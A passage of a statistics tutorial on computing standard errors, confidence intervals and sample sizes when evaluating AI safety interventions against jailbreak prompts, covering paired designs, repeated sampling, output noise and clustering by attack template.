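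Azriel and colleagues show that smaller strata (blocks of similar units) tend to lower the true variance, but their conservative estimator then tends to overestimate it by more. They expect an intermediate block size to work best.

### Adjusting for what is known about each prompt

Some useful information about prompts is numerical. For example, a company may know how often each prompt jailbroke an older model, which probably predicts how often it will jailbreak the new one. Regression can use such a covariate (a characteristic recorded before the random assignment) to correct for chance differences between the arms.

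Simply adding covariates to the regression is risky, as the statistician David Freedman argued in 2008. *Regression Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials with Many Covariates* (Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu, 2023) summarises his objections: the adjusted estimate is slightly biased and can be less precise than the plain difference, and the ordinary standard errors can be wrong even in large samples.

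Lin's reply, *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (2012), addresses the problems of precision and standard errors. The analyst subtracts from each covariate its mean over all $N$ prompts, then regresses the outcome on the treatment, the covariates, and the product of the treatment with each covariate. This is equivalent to fitting one regression to the treated prompts and another to the controls, using each to predict the outcome for all $N$ prompts, and taking the difference between the two average predictions. In large samples, the result is never less precise than the plain difference in means, and the robust standard error is either correct or too large. Neither property requires the outcome to be linear in the covariates, which is useful for jailbreaks because a straight line can predict probabilities below zero.

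If the covariates are indicators for categories of harm, Lin's regression gives the same estimate as the weighted average over strata. Researchers who did not stratify the assignment can therefore still get most of the gain in precision from stratifying, provided that every category has prompts in both arms. The usual robust standard error treats the covariate means as fixed, so for the generalized effect it needs the same kind of addition that raised 1.08 to 1.29 points.

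The guarantees hold for a small number of covariates. Analysts of language models may want to include many, because software can turn any prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represent its content. With 200 prompts per arm and 300 such numbers as covariates, the regression within each arm has no unique solution. Problems begin with far fewer covariates. In Chiang and colleagues' theory, if each arm's regression has $p$ coefficients and no prompt has unusually high leverage, the possible bias of Lin's estimate relative to its standard error grows roughly as $p/\sqrt{N}$. With 400 prompts, $p/\sqrt{N}$ reaches 1 at 20 coefficients. The actual bias depends on the data and may be far smaller, but with that many coefficients it is no longer safe to ignore.

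The bias arises because each prompt influences the regression that predicts its own outcome. Chiang and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, which predicts each prompt's outcome from a regression fitted without that prompt. This removes the bias term without increasing the leading parts of the variance. They combine it with a corrected form of HC3, because standard errors that ignore the number of covariates can differ considerably from the actual variability in finite samples. For a typical jailbreak study, choosing one or two strong predictors, such as the prompt's success rate against an earlier model, before seeing the results is simpler.

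## When every prompt is run under both arms and sampled several times

When researchers can run every prompt both with and without the intervention, neither arm gets harder prompts by chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which one Qwen model answered each of 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a dataset of harmful requests, 25 times with a basic safety prompt and 25 times without it. This produced 15,650 outputs from only 313 prompts, and a correct standard error must account for both numbers.

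Suppose an engineer runs 100 harmful prompts ten times under an old system prompt and ten times under a new one. The new system prompt lowers the jailbreak probability of 50 prompts from 60% to 20% and leaves the other 50 at 10%. The average jailbreak rate falls from 35% to 15%, an effect of −20 percentage points. (The prompts are unrelated here. Prompts that share a template, an attack method or a user need a further correction, which comes later.)

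### One difference per prompt

The engineer first averages the $K$ outputs for each prompt in each arm, which gives two rates per prompt, $\hat p_i(1)$ and $\hat p_i(0)$. Subtracting them gives one difference per prompt, $d_i = \hat p_i(1) - \hat p_i(0)$. The estimated effect is the mean $\bar d$ of these $n$ differences, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2.$$

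If a prompt produces six jailbreaks in ten outputs under the old system prompt and two in ten under the new one, it enters this calculation as a single number, −0.4. In the example, $s_d$ is typically about 0.26, so the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points.

Regression software gives the same result if the analyst regresses all 2,000 labels on a treatment indicator and clusters the standard error by prompt. A cluster-robust standard error allows any correlation between outputs in the same cluster, because it adds up the residuals within each cluster before squaring them. A treated output's residual is its label minus the treated rate, and a control output's residual is its label minus the control rate. The contribution of prompt $i$ to the error of the estimate is therefore

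$$\frac{1}{nK}\left[\sum_k (Y_{i1k} - \bar Y_1) - \sum_k (Y_{i0k} - \bar Y_0)\right] = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{n}.$$

Squaring these contributions and adding them up gives $\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2/n^2$, which is $s_d^2/n$ multiplied by $(n-1)/n$. With 100 prompts, the two standard errors differ by half a percent, and a small-sample correction analogous to HC2 removes the difference.

The regression and the differences agree exactly only if every prompt has the same number of outputs. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested two system prompts meant to stop Gemini models from flattering users, on 350 prompts. In its data, 87 combinations of prompt, model and system prompt appeared five times, apparently because of reruns after failed batches, so they had five times the normal weight in every average. Counting each combination once changed the average flattery score without a system prompt only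 from 2.21 to 2.22 on a five-point scale. The imbalance would have mattered more if the reruns had fallen mainly on difficult prompts. Averaging within each prompt first avoids the problem.

### Prompt variance and output noise

An observed difference is the sum of the true effect on the prompt and an error from sampling only $K$ outputs per arm, $d_i = \tau_i + e_i$. The average of $K$ independent outputs with jailbreak probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/K$, and the variances of the two arms add up. The error $e_i$ therefore has variance $\sigma_i^2/K$, where

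$$\sigma_i^2 = p_i(1)[1-p_i(1)] + p_i(0)[1-p_i(0)].$$

For every prompt, $e_i$ is zero on average, so it is uncorrelated with $\tau_i$ across prompts. The variance of $d_i$ is then the sum of the two variances, and dividing by $n$ gives the formula from the beginning:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right).$$

In the example, the true effects are −0.4 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.04. The output noise $\sigma_i^2$ is $0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40$ for the prompts that the intervention affects and $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$ for the others, or 0.29 on average. With ten outputs, the variance of the estimate is $(0.04 + 0.029)/100$, which gives the standard error of 2.6 points above.

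The engineer does not need to know the two parts separately to get the standard error for the generalized effect (the effect on the population the prompts represent), because the spread of the differences already contains both. For the benchmark effect (the effect on these 100 prompts), only the output noise counts, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.029/100}$, or 1.7 points. The spread of the differences is no use here, since it also includes real variation in the effect. The engineer has to measure how much repeated outputs for the same prompt disagree:

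$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1)[1-\hat p_i(1)] + \hat p_i(0)[1-\hat p_i(0)]}{K-1}.$$

The divisor is $K-1$ because each $\hat p_i$ is calculated from the same outputs whose spread it helps to measure. Dividing by $K$ instead would halve the estimated variance when there are two outputs per prompt and arm. With only one output per prompt and arm, the formula is undefined, but the engineer can use $s_d/\sqrt n$ as a cautious substitute. In the example, this would give 5.7 points instead of the correct 5.4.

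Subtracting the estimated output noise from $s_d^2$ gives an estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)$, which measures how much the effect differs between prompts. Without this subtraction, the estimate includes output noise and overstates how much the effect varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tests the correction on two models' answers to a set of mathematics questions, with five answers per question. The uncorrected estimate of the variance between questions had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

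Some researchers measure output noise by running the whole test several times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. This is valid but discards information, since it reduces five runs to five numbers. In a simulation in the same paper, with 100 questions and five runs, this method's variance estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the answers to each question.

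A company may have a fixed list of 400 forbidden requests but be able to test only 100 of them. This case falls between a fixed list tested in full and an unlimited population. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a random subset of $M$ items from a benchmark of $N_0$. The part due to differences between items is multiplied by $1 - M/N_0$, and the noise part is unchanged. For the company, the variance would be $(0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.029)/100$, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

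The benchmark formula requires the outputs for each prompt to be independent. If an API caches its response and returns the same text ten times, the estimated noise is zero, even though a fresh response might well differ. The standard error computed from the differences remains valid for the generalized effect, however correlated the outputs for the same prompt are.

### Ignoring the pairs and counting outputs as independent

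Four calculations on the engineer's data give four different standard errors:

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the 100 differences | 2.6 | −25.1 to −14.9 | Generalized effect |
| Output noise only | 1.7 | −23.3 to −16.7 | Benchmark effect |
| Two separate sets of 100 prompt averages | 3.1 | −26.0 to −14.0 | Neither |
| Two sets of 1,000 independent outputs | 1.9 | −23.7 to −16.3 | Neither |

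The value of 3.1 would be right if the engineer had used a different set of 100 prompts for each system prompt. When the prompts are shared, a set that happens to be hard raises both jailbreak rates, and part of that error cancels in the difference. This subtracts twice the covariance between the two jailbreak probabilities, here $2 \times 0.0125$, from the per-prompt variance, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.094/100 to 0.069/100. An engineer who ignored the pairing would need 36% more prompts to report an equally narrow interval.

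Pairing helps more when the correlation between the arms is higher. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. In the example, the correlation between the two arms' observed prompt averages is 0.36.

The figure of 1.9 comes from the textbook formula for proportions, $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65/1000 + 0.15 \times 0.85/1000}$. In the control arm, $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.2275$ is the sum of the variance between prompts, 0.0625, and the average variance within prompts, 0.165. For the benchmark effect, the formula should not include the between-prompt variance, so the interval is slightly too wide and covers the true effect about 97% of the time. For the generalized effect, the variance of the effects across prompts should be divided by the 100 prompts, but the formula effectively divides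 by the 1,000 outputs, so the interval covers the true effect only about 84% of the time.

Counting outputs as independent can also make the interval too wide. This would happen for both targets if the new system prompt had the same effect on every prompt, because differences in difficulty between prompts would cancel when the arms are compared but still inflate the formula's standard error.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake for single scores. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompt templates. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals that were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard could not be statistically distinguished. The numbers are specific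 to programming problems and a low sampling temperature of 0.3, at which about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

The mistake also occurs in work on jailbreaks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) put Wilson intervals around their jailbreak rates. These are intervals for a single proportion that work better than the usual normal interval near 0% and 100%. The paper runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and counts every pair of prompt and seed, so $n = 5{,}000$. At a rate of 50%, the interval extends 1.4 percentage points to either side, compared with 3.1 for $n = 1{,}000$.

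The narrower interval is too narrow for conclusions about new prompts unless all prompts have the same success probability. If the five seeds always agreed for each prompt, it would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt 5$, or about 2.2. The interval is defensible for the average rate on these same 1,000 prompts over new, independent seeds. If anything, it is too wide for that purpose, because differences between fixed prompts are not a source of error.

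A correction requires labels for individual outputs, or at least a count for each prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) normally averages within prompts, but its authors had not kept the individual labels for one set of rates. They calculated those rates from 670 outputs per condition but used the number of prompts, $n = 52$, for the Wilson intervals. Such intervals are conservative for a single rate because they treat all the outputs for a prompt as no more informative than one.

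*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. The share of prompts that produced such a response has an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, because the card does not report how many there were.

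### How often refusals flip

Output noise would be a minor issue if models nearly always treated the same request in the same way. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each output as a refusal, a partial response or compliance. A request "flips" if its outputs do not all get the same label:

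| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 | Flips across all 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of the flips involve the middle category, partial responses. If partial responses count as refusals, the average share of requests that flip across all 20 outputs falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. If they count as compliance, it falls to 17.8%. The flips are also concentrated in certain topics. In a more detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

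Even at temperature zero, Llama gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences on the graphics processors cause this variation. Some flips come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 produced identical texts. The judge therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero, and probably more, because this check cannot detect judge errors on texts that differ.

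*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar pattern, also at temperature zero. Between 12% and 58% of responses were identical from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The paper attributes this to the other requests processed in the same batch, which change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can change which of two nearly tied words is chosen, and the rest of the response then differs too. Researchers who assume that output noise is zero at temperature zero would therefore report a standard error of zero for a benchmark effect that changes when they repeat the study.

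The variance formula uses the average of $p(1-p)$, which the engineer can estimate from as few as two outputs per prompt and arm. The share of requests that flip cannot replace this average, because it grows with the number of outputs. A request with a 5% chance of compliance flips in about 23% of sets of five outputs and in 64% of sets of twenty. If the judge labels every output separately, the estimate of $p(1-p)$ already includes the judge's random errors.

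Larsen concludes that a single output per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment and recommends at least three, because for Llama one output matches the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat sampling when classifying individual prompts as safe or unsafe. The argument is weaker for estimating an average rate, because a single output per prompt gives an unbiased estimate and the errors on individual prompts largely cancel.

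Taking a majority vote for each prompt would change the effect being estimated. With many outputs per prompt, the 50 prompts in the example whose jailbreak rate falls from 60% to 20% would change from "jailbroken" to "safe", and the others would stay "safe". The share of prompts labelled "jailbroken" would fall by 50 points, although the overall jailbreak rate falls by only 20.

### Miller's advice and measurements of the two kinds of noise

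Miller makes five recommendations for comparing models, and four apply directly to safety interventions. Researchers should report standard errors based on the spread of question scores, cluster them when questions are related, analyse the differences on shared questions and calculate before the study which effects it could detect. The fifth is to reduce output noise, either by sampling several answers or by replacing the sampled answer with the probability the model assigns to the correct one. Using probabilities works for multiple-choice questions with one-word answers, but whether a jailbreak succeeded usually depends on the whole response, so in practice researchers have to sample several outputs.

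Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose that at temperature zero the model always did whatever it does more than half the time at its normal temperature. In the example, the effect would then be −100 points for half the prompts and zero for the rest. Output noise would vanish, but the variance of the effects would rise from 0.04 to 0.25, and the standard error for the generalized effect would rise from 2.6 to 5.0 points. Long responses do not follow this simple rule, but lowering the temperature still shifts noise from one kind to the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise (output noise) dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise (the variation between questions) dominated at 0.2, with about the same total.

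That paper's main result comes from comparing every pair of models on many tests. In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so sampling more answers can make a comparison much more precise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. The combined gain from pairing and averaging is clearest for the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, with models that solve about half of them:

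| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

All these tests score answers as right or wrong, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Safety interventions could differ in either direction. A model that refuses nearly every request has little output noise, and an intervention aimed at one kind of attack can have very uneven effects, which raises the data noise. In the example, the variance of the effects is 0.04. Output noise is about seven times that with one output per arm (0.29), but smaller than that with ten (0.029).

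### More outputs or more prompts

A study has 80% power for an effect if it would find a significant result in 80% of repetitions. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With the variances of the example:

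| Prompts | Outputs per prompt and arm | Total outputs | Standard error, generalized effect | Detectable generalized effect | Detectable benchmark effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 5.7 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

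The last three columns are in percentage points. For the generalized effect, going from one output to ten more than halves the standard error, but going from ten to fifty reduces it by only another half a point and requires five times as many outputs. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 2.0 points even with unlimited outputs. Doubling the number of prompts always divides the standard error by $\sqrt 2$. For the benchmark effect, only the total number of outputs matters.

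If the number of outputs is fixed and prompts are unlimited, the best design for estimating the generalized effect is therefore to sample one output per prompt in each arm. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) and *CyclicJudge* (2026) derive the same rule for other measurements. *CyclicJudge* adds that once researchers have used all their prompts, they should sample any remaining outputs from those same prompts.

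Good prompts are rarely free, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repetitions when each new problem has a cost. For a paired comparison it becomes

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_o}},$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of a prompt and $c_o$ the cost of producing and labelling one output in each arm. In the example the ratio of the variances is 7.25, and ten outputs are the best choice if a prompt costs about 14 times as much as a pair of outputs. In Zhou and colleagues' study, five runs were optimal only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by no more than 14%. They were estimating single scores, where differences in difficulty between problems remain in the variance. Pairing removes most of those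 differences, so repetition is worth more in a comparison of two arms.

Even when repetition adds little precision, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot study with two or three runs, because a single run cannot separate the two kinds of variance. An engineer who knows both can calculate the number of prompts needed to detect an effect $\delta$. Miller's formula, for equal numbers of outputs in both arms, is

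$$n = \frac{2.8^2\left(\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting an effect of 5 points would require about 217 prompts with ten outputs each per arm. This estimate is cautious, because a weaker version of the same intervention would also have effects that vary less across prompts. If the 50 responsive prompts fell by 11 points instead of 40, the average effect would be 5.5 points, and the original 100 prompts would be enough to detect it with 80% power.

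Standard sample-size calculators are a common source of error at this stage. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models that answer 65% and 60% of the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The correct number of questions is 1,028. Three widely used calculators give the number for each arm of an unpaired study, and users who multiply it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing get 515, about half of what they need. (Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for paired differences.)

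Kotawala also warns against reading too much into a barely significant result. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, a second study of the same size has about a 50% chance of finding a significant result. For 80% power, it would need roughly twice as many prompts, with the same number of outputs per prompt.

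## When prompts share a template, an attack method or a user

A standard error based on one difference per prompt is correct for new prompts if the prompts are unrelated. Jailbreak prompts are often related because attackers and benchmark authors reuse templates, inserting many different harmful requests into the same fixed text, such as a role-play story. Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together.

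Suppose an engineer inserts 600 different requests into 12 templates, 50 per template, and runs each resulting prompt once with and once without a new system prompt. The jailbreak rate falls by 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and 0 percentage points on eleven of the templates and rises by 20 points on the twelfth. The average fall is 15 points. Within a template, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points. If the claim is about these 12 templates, the standard error is $50/\sqrt{600}$, or about 2.0 points. If the claim is about jailbreak templates in general, the standard error is about 4.9 points, because the 12 templates are then a sample and another engineer would have collected different ones.

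### Sampling and assignment as reasons to cluster

Clustering a standard error means treating groups, rather than single prompts, as the independent units. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have a reason to cluster only if they sampled some groups from a larger population of groups or assigned the treatment by group. They reject two methods that many researchers use to decide, which are checking for correlation within groups, and calculating the standard error both ways and reporting the larger one.

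Their simplest case has no treatment. A researcher draws people at random from a whole population and averages their incomes. The ordinary standard error is correct because the researcher sampled individuals rather than regions. Clustering by region would make the standard error larger, since incomes are correlated within regions, and the confidence interval would be too wide, possibly by a large margin.

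The 2017 draft by Abadie and colleagues contains a simulation with a treatment. The population has 10 million units in 100 groups of equal size. The effect is +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero, and a separate coin toss decides the treatment of each unit. The simulation draws about 100,000 units at random, with all groups represented, and repeats this 10,000 times. Without clustering, the 95% intervals covered the true average 95.0% of the time. With clustering, they covered it 100.0% of the time. (The average standard errors in the draft, 0.007 and 0.051, fit effects of ±0.5 better than ±1, but this makes no difference to the conclusion.)

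The same can happen with attack templates. Suppose a company tests 100 templates with 100 prompts each and tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to apply the intervention. Without the intervention, the jailbreak rate is 40% on every template. With it, the rate is 20% on half of the templates and 60% on the other half. The standard error is 1.0 percentage points without clustering and 2.2 when clustered by template. The smaller figure is correct if the company only cares about these 100 templates, however strongly results are correlated within templates. If the templates are a sample from thousands in circulation, 2.2 is correct, and a 95% interval based on 1.0 would cover the average effect over all templates only about 61% of the time.

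The data are the same in both cases, so no test on them can show whether there are templates the company did not try. Abadie and colleagues conclude that this information has to come from outside the sample. But the data can show whether the treated share differs between groups, which is the sign of assignment by group.

The correlations of the residuals and of the treatment within groups do not reliably predict whether clustering will change the standard error. In one sample from the 2017 draft, both correlations were 0.001, yet clustering multiplied the standard error by 25. The clustered formula depends on the product of the residual and the treatment, and that product had a correlation of 0.5 within groups. If the treatment helps in one group and harms in another, treated units have high residuals in the first group and low residuals in the second, which is hard to see in either variable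 alone.

For comparisons of safety interventions, the argument leads to the following choices:

| How the arms were formed | Claim is about these templates only | Claim is about templates like these |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt runs in both arms | Use differences between prompts within each template | Cluster by template |
| Each prompt goes to one arm at random | Do not cluster | Cluster by template |
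| Each template goes to one arm as a whole | Cluster by template | Cluster by template |

Clustering by template also takes care of repeated outputs for the same prompt, because all outputs for a prompt belong to the same template.

### When the study contains every group

An engineer who clusters by template although the study covers every relevant template gets a standard error that is too large. If the groups are of equal size, Abadie and colleagues' formula for the excess in the variance reduces to

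$$\frac{q\,S_\tau^2}{G},$$

where $G$ is the number of groups in the study, $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between groups, and $q$ is the share of all relevant groups that the study includes. The excess disappears if the effect is the same in every group or if the study includes only a tiny share of them. Heterogeneous effects are therefore what makes the choice matter.

The 2017 draft proposed to estimate the excess and subtract it. With $n_g$ prompts in group $g$, $N$ prompts in all, an estimated effect $\hat\tau_g$ in each group and a clustered variance $\hat V_{\text{cluster}}$, the corrected variance is

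$$\hat V_{\text{cluster}} - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_g n_g^2(\hat\tau_g - \hat\tau)^2.$$

This does not work well. On the 12 templates, where every prompt ran in both arms, the two terms are equal, so the corrected variance is zero. The estimated effects differ between templates partly because each comes from only 50 prompts, and the subtraction removes this noise along with the real differences. Abadie and colleagues dropped the method from the revised paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, and report that direct subtraction often produced negative variances.

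With paired data the engineer can avoid the problem by never including the differences between templates in the first place:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_g n_g s_g^2,$$

where $s_g^2$ is the sample variance of the paired differences within template $g$. This gives the 2.0 points from the beginning. If the 12 templates were a random half of a list of 24, half of the variance between templates would count, and the standard error would be 3.8 points.

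The revised paper covers a harder case, where the study includes all groups but treats a larger share of some than of others. On a live system, for example, routing rules may send 70% of role-play conversations and 40% of other conversations to the new version. The unclustered standard error is then too small and the clustered one usually too large. Abadie and colleagues offer two replacements. To compute the first, the causal cluster variance, the analyst splits the data at random, estimates each group's effect on one part, and uses those estimates to correct the clustered variance on the other part, so that the same noise does not enter twice. The second, the two-stage cluster bootstrap, simulates new assignments. It gives each group a treated share drawn at random from the shares observed across all groups, then resamples treated and control units within the group to match that share.

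They tested both on simulated experiments built from US census data, with 52 groups (the states, Washington and Puerto Rico). The coverage of 95% intervals for the difference in means was:

| Simulated experiment | Not clustered | Clustered | Causal cluster variance | Two-stage bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated share and effect both vary moderately | 46.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 94.7% |
| Treated share varies widely, effect is constant | 30.8% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
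| Treated share is constant, effect varies widely | 95.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% |

The last row describes a company that assigns each prompt independently at random, in which case the plain robust standard error is fine. In the real census data, which relate earnings to college attendance, the standard error was 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with it, and 0.0035 with the causal cluster variance.

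Both replacements need many treated and many control observations in every group. With 12 templates and 25 prompts per arm in each, the estimated effects would be too noisy for the correction to help much. It is then better to compare the arms within each template and average the results, as in a stratified experiment. Making this within-group comparison by adding an indicator for each group reduced the true standard error by 60% in the experiment in the first row.

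### The advice to use the largest groups

Econometricians long recommended using large clusters rather than a selective approach. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, described a consensus to "use bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", up to the point where too few clusters remain. MacKinnon (2021) lists this as a rule of thumb for nested groups such as cities within states. The rationale is that clustering at too low a level can make the interval much too narrow, while erring towards a higher level seemed to do little harm.

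Abadie and colleagues show that clustering can make standard errors much too large if the study includes every group, as economists' data usually include every American state. Jailbreak studies can't include every template that attackers will use, because nobody has a list of them. For a claim about future attacks, both approaches therefore lead to clustering by template.

Suppose the 12 templates belong to three families: role-play, encoded text and long conversations. The older advice would suggest clustering by family, or at least considering it. But if the engineer wants to know the effect on new templates from these three families, the families are fixed and clustering by template is correct. If the claim extends to families that nobody has invented yet, the study has only three independent observations. The 95% interval would then extend 4.30 standard errors to either side, compared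 with 2.20 for 12 independent templates. Even this wider interval relies on the three families being a fair sample of future ones. It would be more sensible to limit the claim to the families tested.

### The cluster-robust formula and its corrections

For paired data, let $d_i$ be the difference for prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ the average difference. The engineer adds up the deviations from the average within each template and squares the sums:

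$$R_g = \sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d), \qquad \hat V_{\text{CR0}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_g R_g^2.$$

Miller gives the same formula for comparing two models on related questions. If deviations within a template tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the variance grows. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary variance. The formula assumes that different templates are independent.

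In the example, each template has 50 prompts, so $R_g/N$ is the template's deviation from the 15-point average, divided by 12. The squared deviations are 625, 400, 225, 100, 25, 25, 0, 25, 100, 225, 225 and 1,225, which add up to 3,200. CR0 is therefore $\sqrt{3200/144}$, or 4.7 points.

Like HC0, CR0 is slightly too small on average, and CR1 to CR3 correct for this in the same ways as HC1 to HC3. The corrections matter more here, because there are usually far fewer templates than prompts. The leverage of a template is its share of all prompts, $h_g = n_g/N$. The table compares the example with a variant in which the template with the largest fall supplies 330 of 660 prompts and the other eleven have 30 each:

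| Version | Contribution of each template | Equal templates (points) | One template with half the prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR0 | $R_g^2/N^2$ | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| CR1 | $\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot R_g^2/N^2$ | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| CR2 | $\frac{1}{1-h_g}\cdot R_g^2/N^2$ | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| CR3 | $\frac{1}{(1-h_g)^2}\cdot R_g^2/N^2$ | 5.1 | 14.0 |

The choice of correction hardly matters when the templates are the same size. In the variant, the large template raises the average from 15 to 26.4 points, closer to its own value, which makes its deviation look small. CR1, the default in most software, does not correct for this because it multiplies every contribution by the same factor. CR2 doubles the large template's contribution, and CR3 quadruples it.

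In a regression with covariates, the leverage becomes a matrix. If $X_g$ holds the regressors of group $g$ and $\hat e_g$ its residuals, all versions have the form

$$\hat V = (X'X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_g X_g' A_g \hat e_g \hat e_g' A_g X_g\Big)(X'X)^{-1}.$$

CR0 uses the identity matrix for $A_g$. CR1 multiplies the CR0 estimate by a constant, usually $\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N-k}$ for $k$ coefficients. CR2 uses $(I-H_g)^{-1/2}$ and CR3 uses $(I-H_g)^{-1}$, where $H_g = X_g(X'X)^{-1}X_g'$.

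CR3 can be calculated as a jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one group left out at a time. Without the template that got worse, the average fall would be 18.2 points, and without the one that improved most it would be 12.7. Squaring the twelve changes in the estimate, adding them up and taking the square root gives the CR3 standard error of 5.1. (Some programs multiply the variance by $(G-1)/G$, which lowers the standard error to 4.9.) *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) uses the jackknife to calculate CR3 efficiently even in very large samples. The paper also notes that CR1 can be unreliable when a few groups are much larger than the rest or when only a few groups are treated.

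A better standard error is not enough when there are few groups, because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. With 12 templates it can easily come out a fifth too low or too high. Intervals should therefore use Student's t-distribution in place of the normal one. Bell and McCaffrey, who introduced CR2 in 2002, also worked out how many degrees of freedom to use. They chose the number at which a t-distribution best matches the variability of the standard error, assuming for this purpose that the errors are independent and have equal variance. For an average of paired differences this comes to

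$$\nu = \left[\sum_g h_g^2 + \sum_{g\ne g'} \frac{h_g^2h_{g'}^2}{(1-h_g)(1-h_{g'})}\right]^{-1}.$$

With 12 equal templates, $\nu$ is 11 and the interval extends 2.20 standard errors to either side, from 4.2 to 25.8 points. CR0 with the usual 1.96 gives a narrower interval, from 5.8 to 24.2 points. If template effects are roughly normal, intervals computed this way cover the true average only about 91% of the time.

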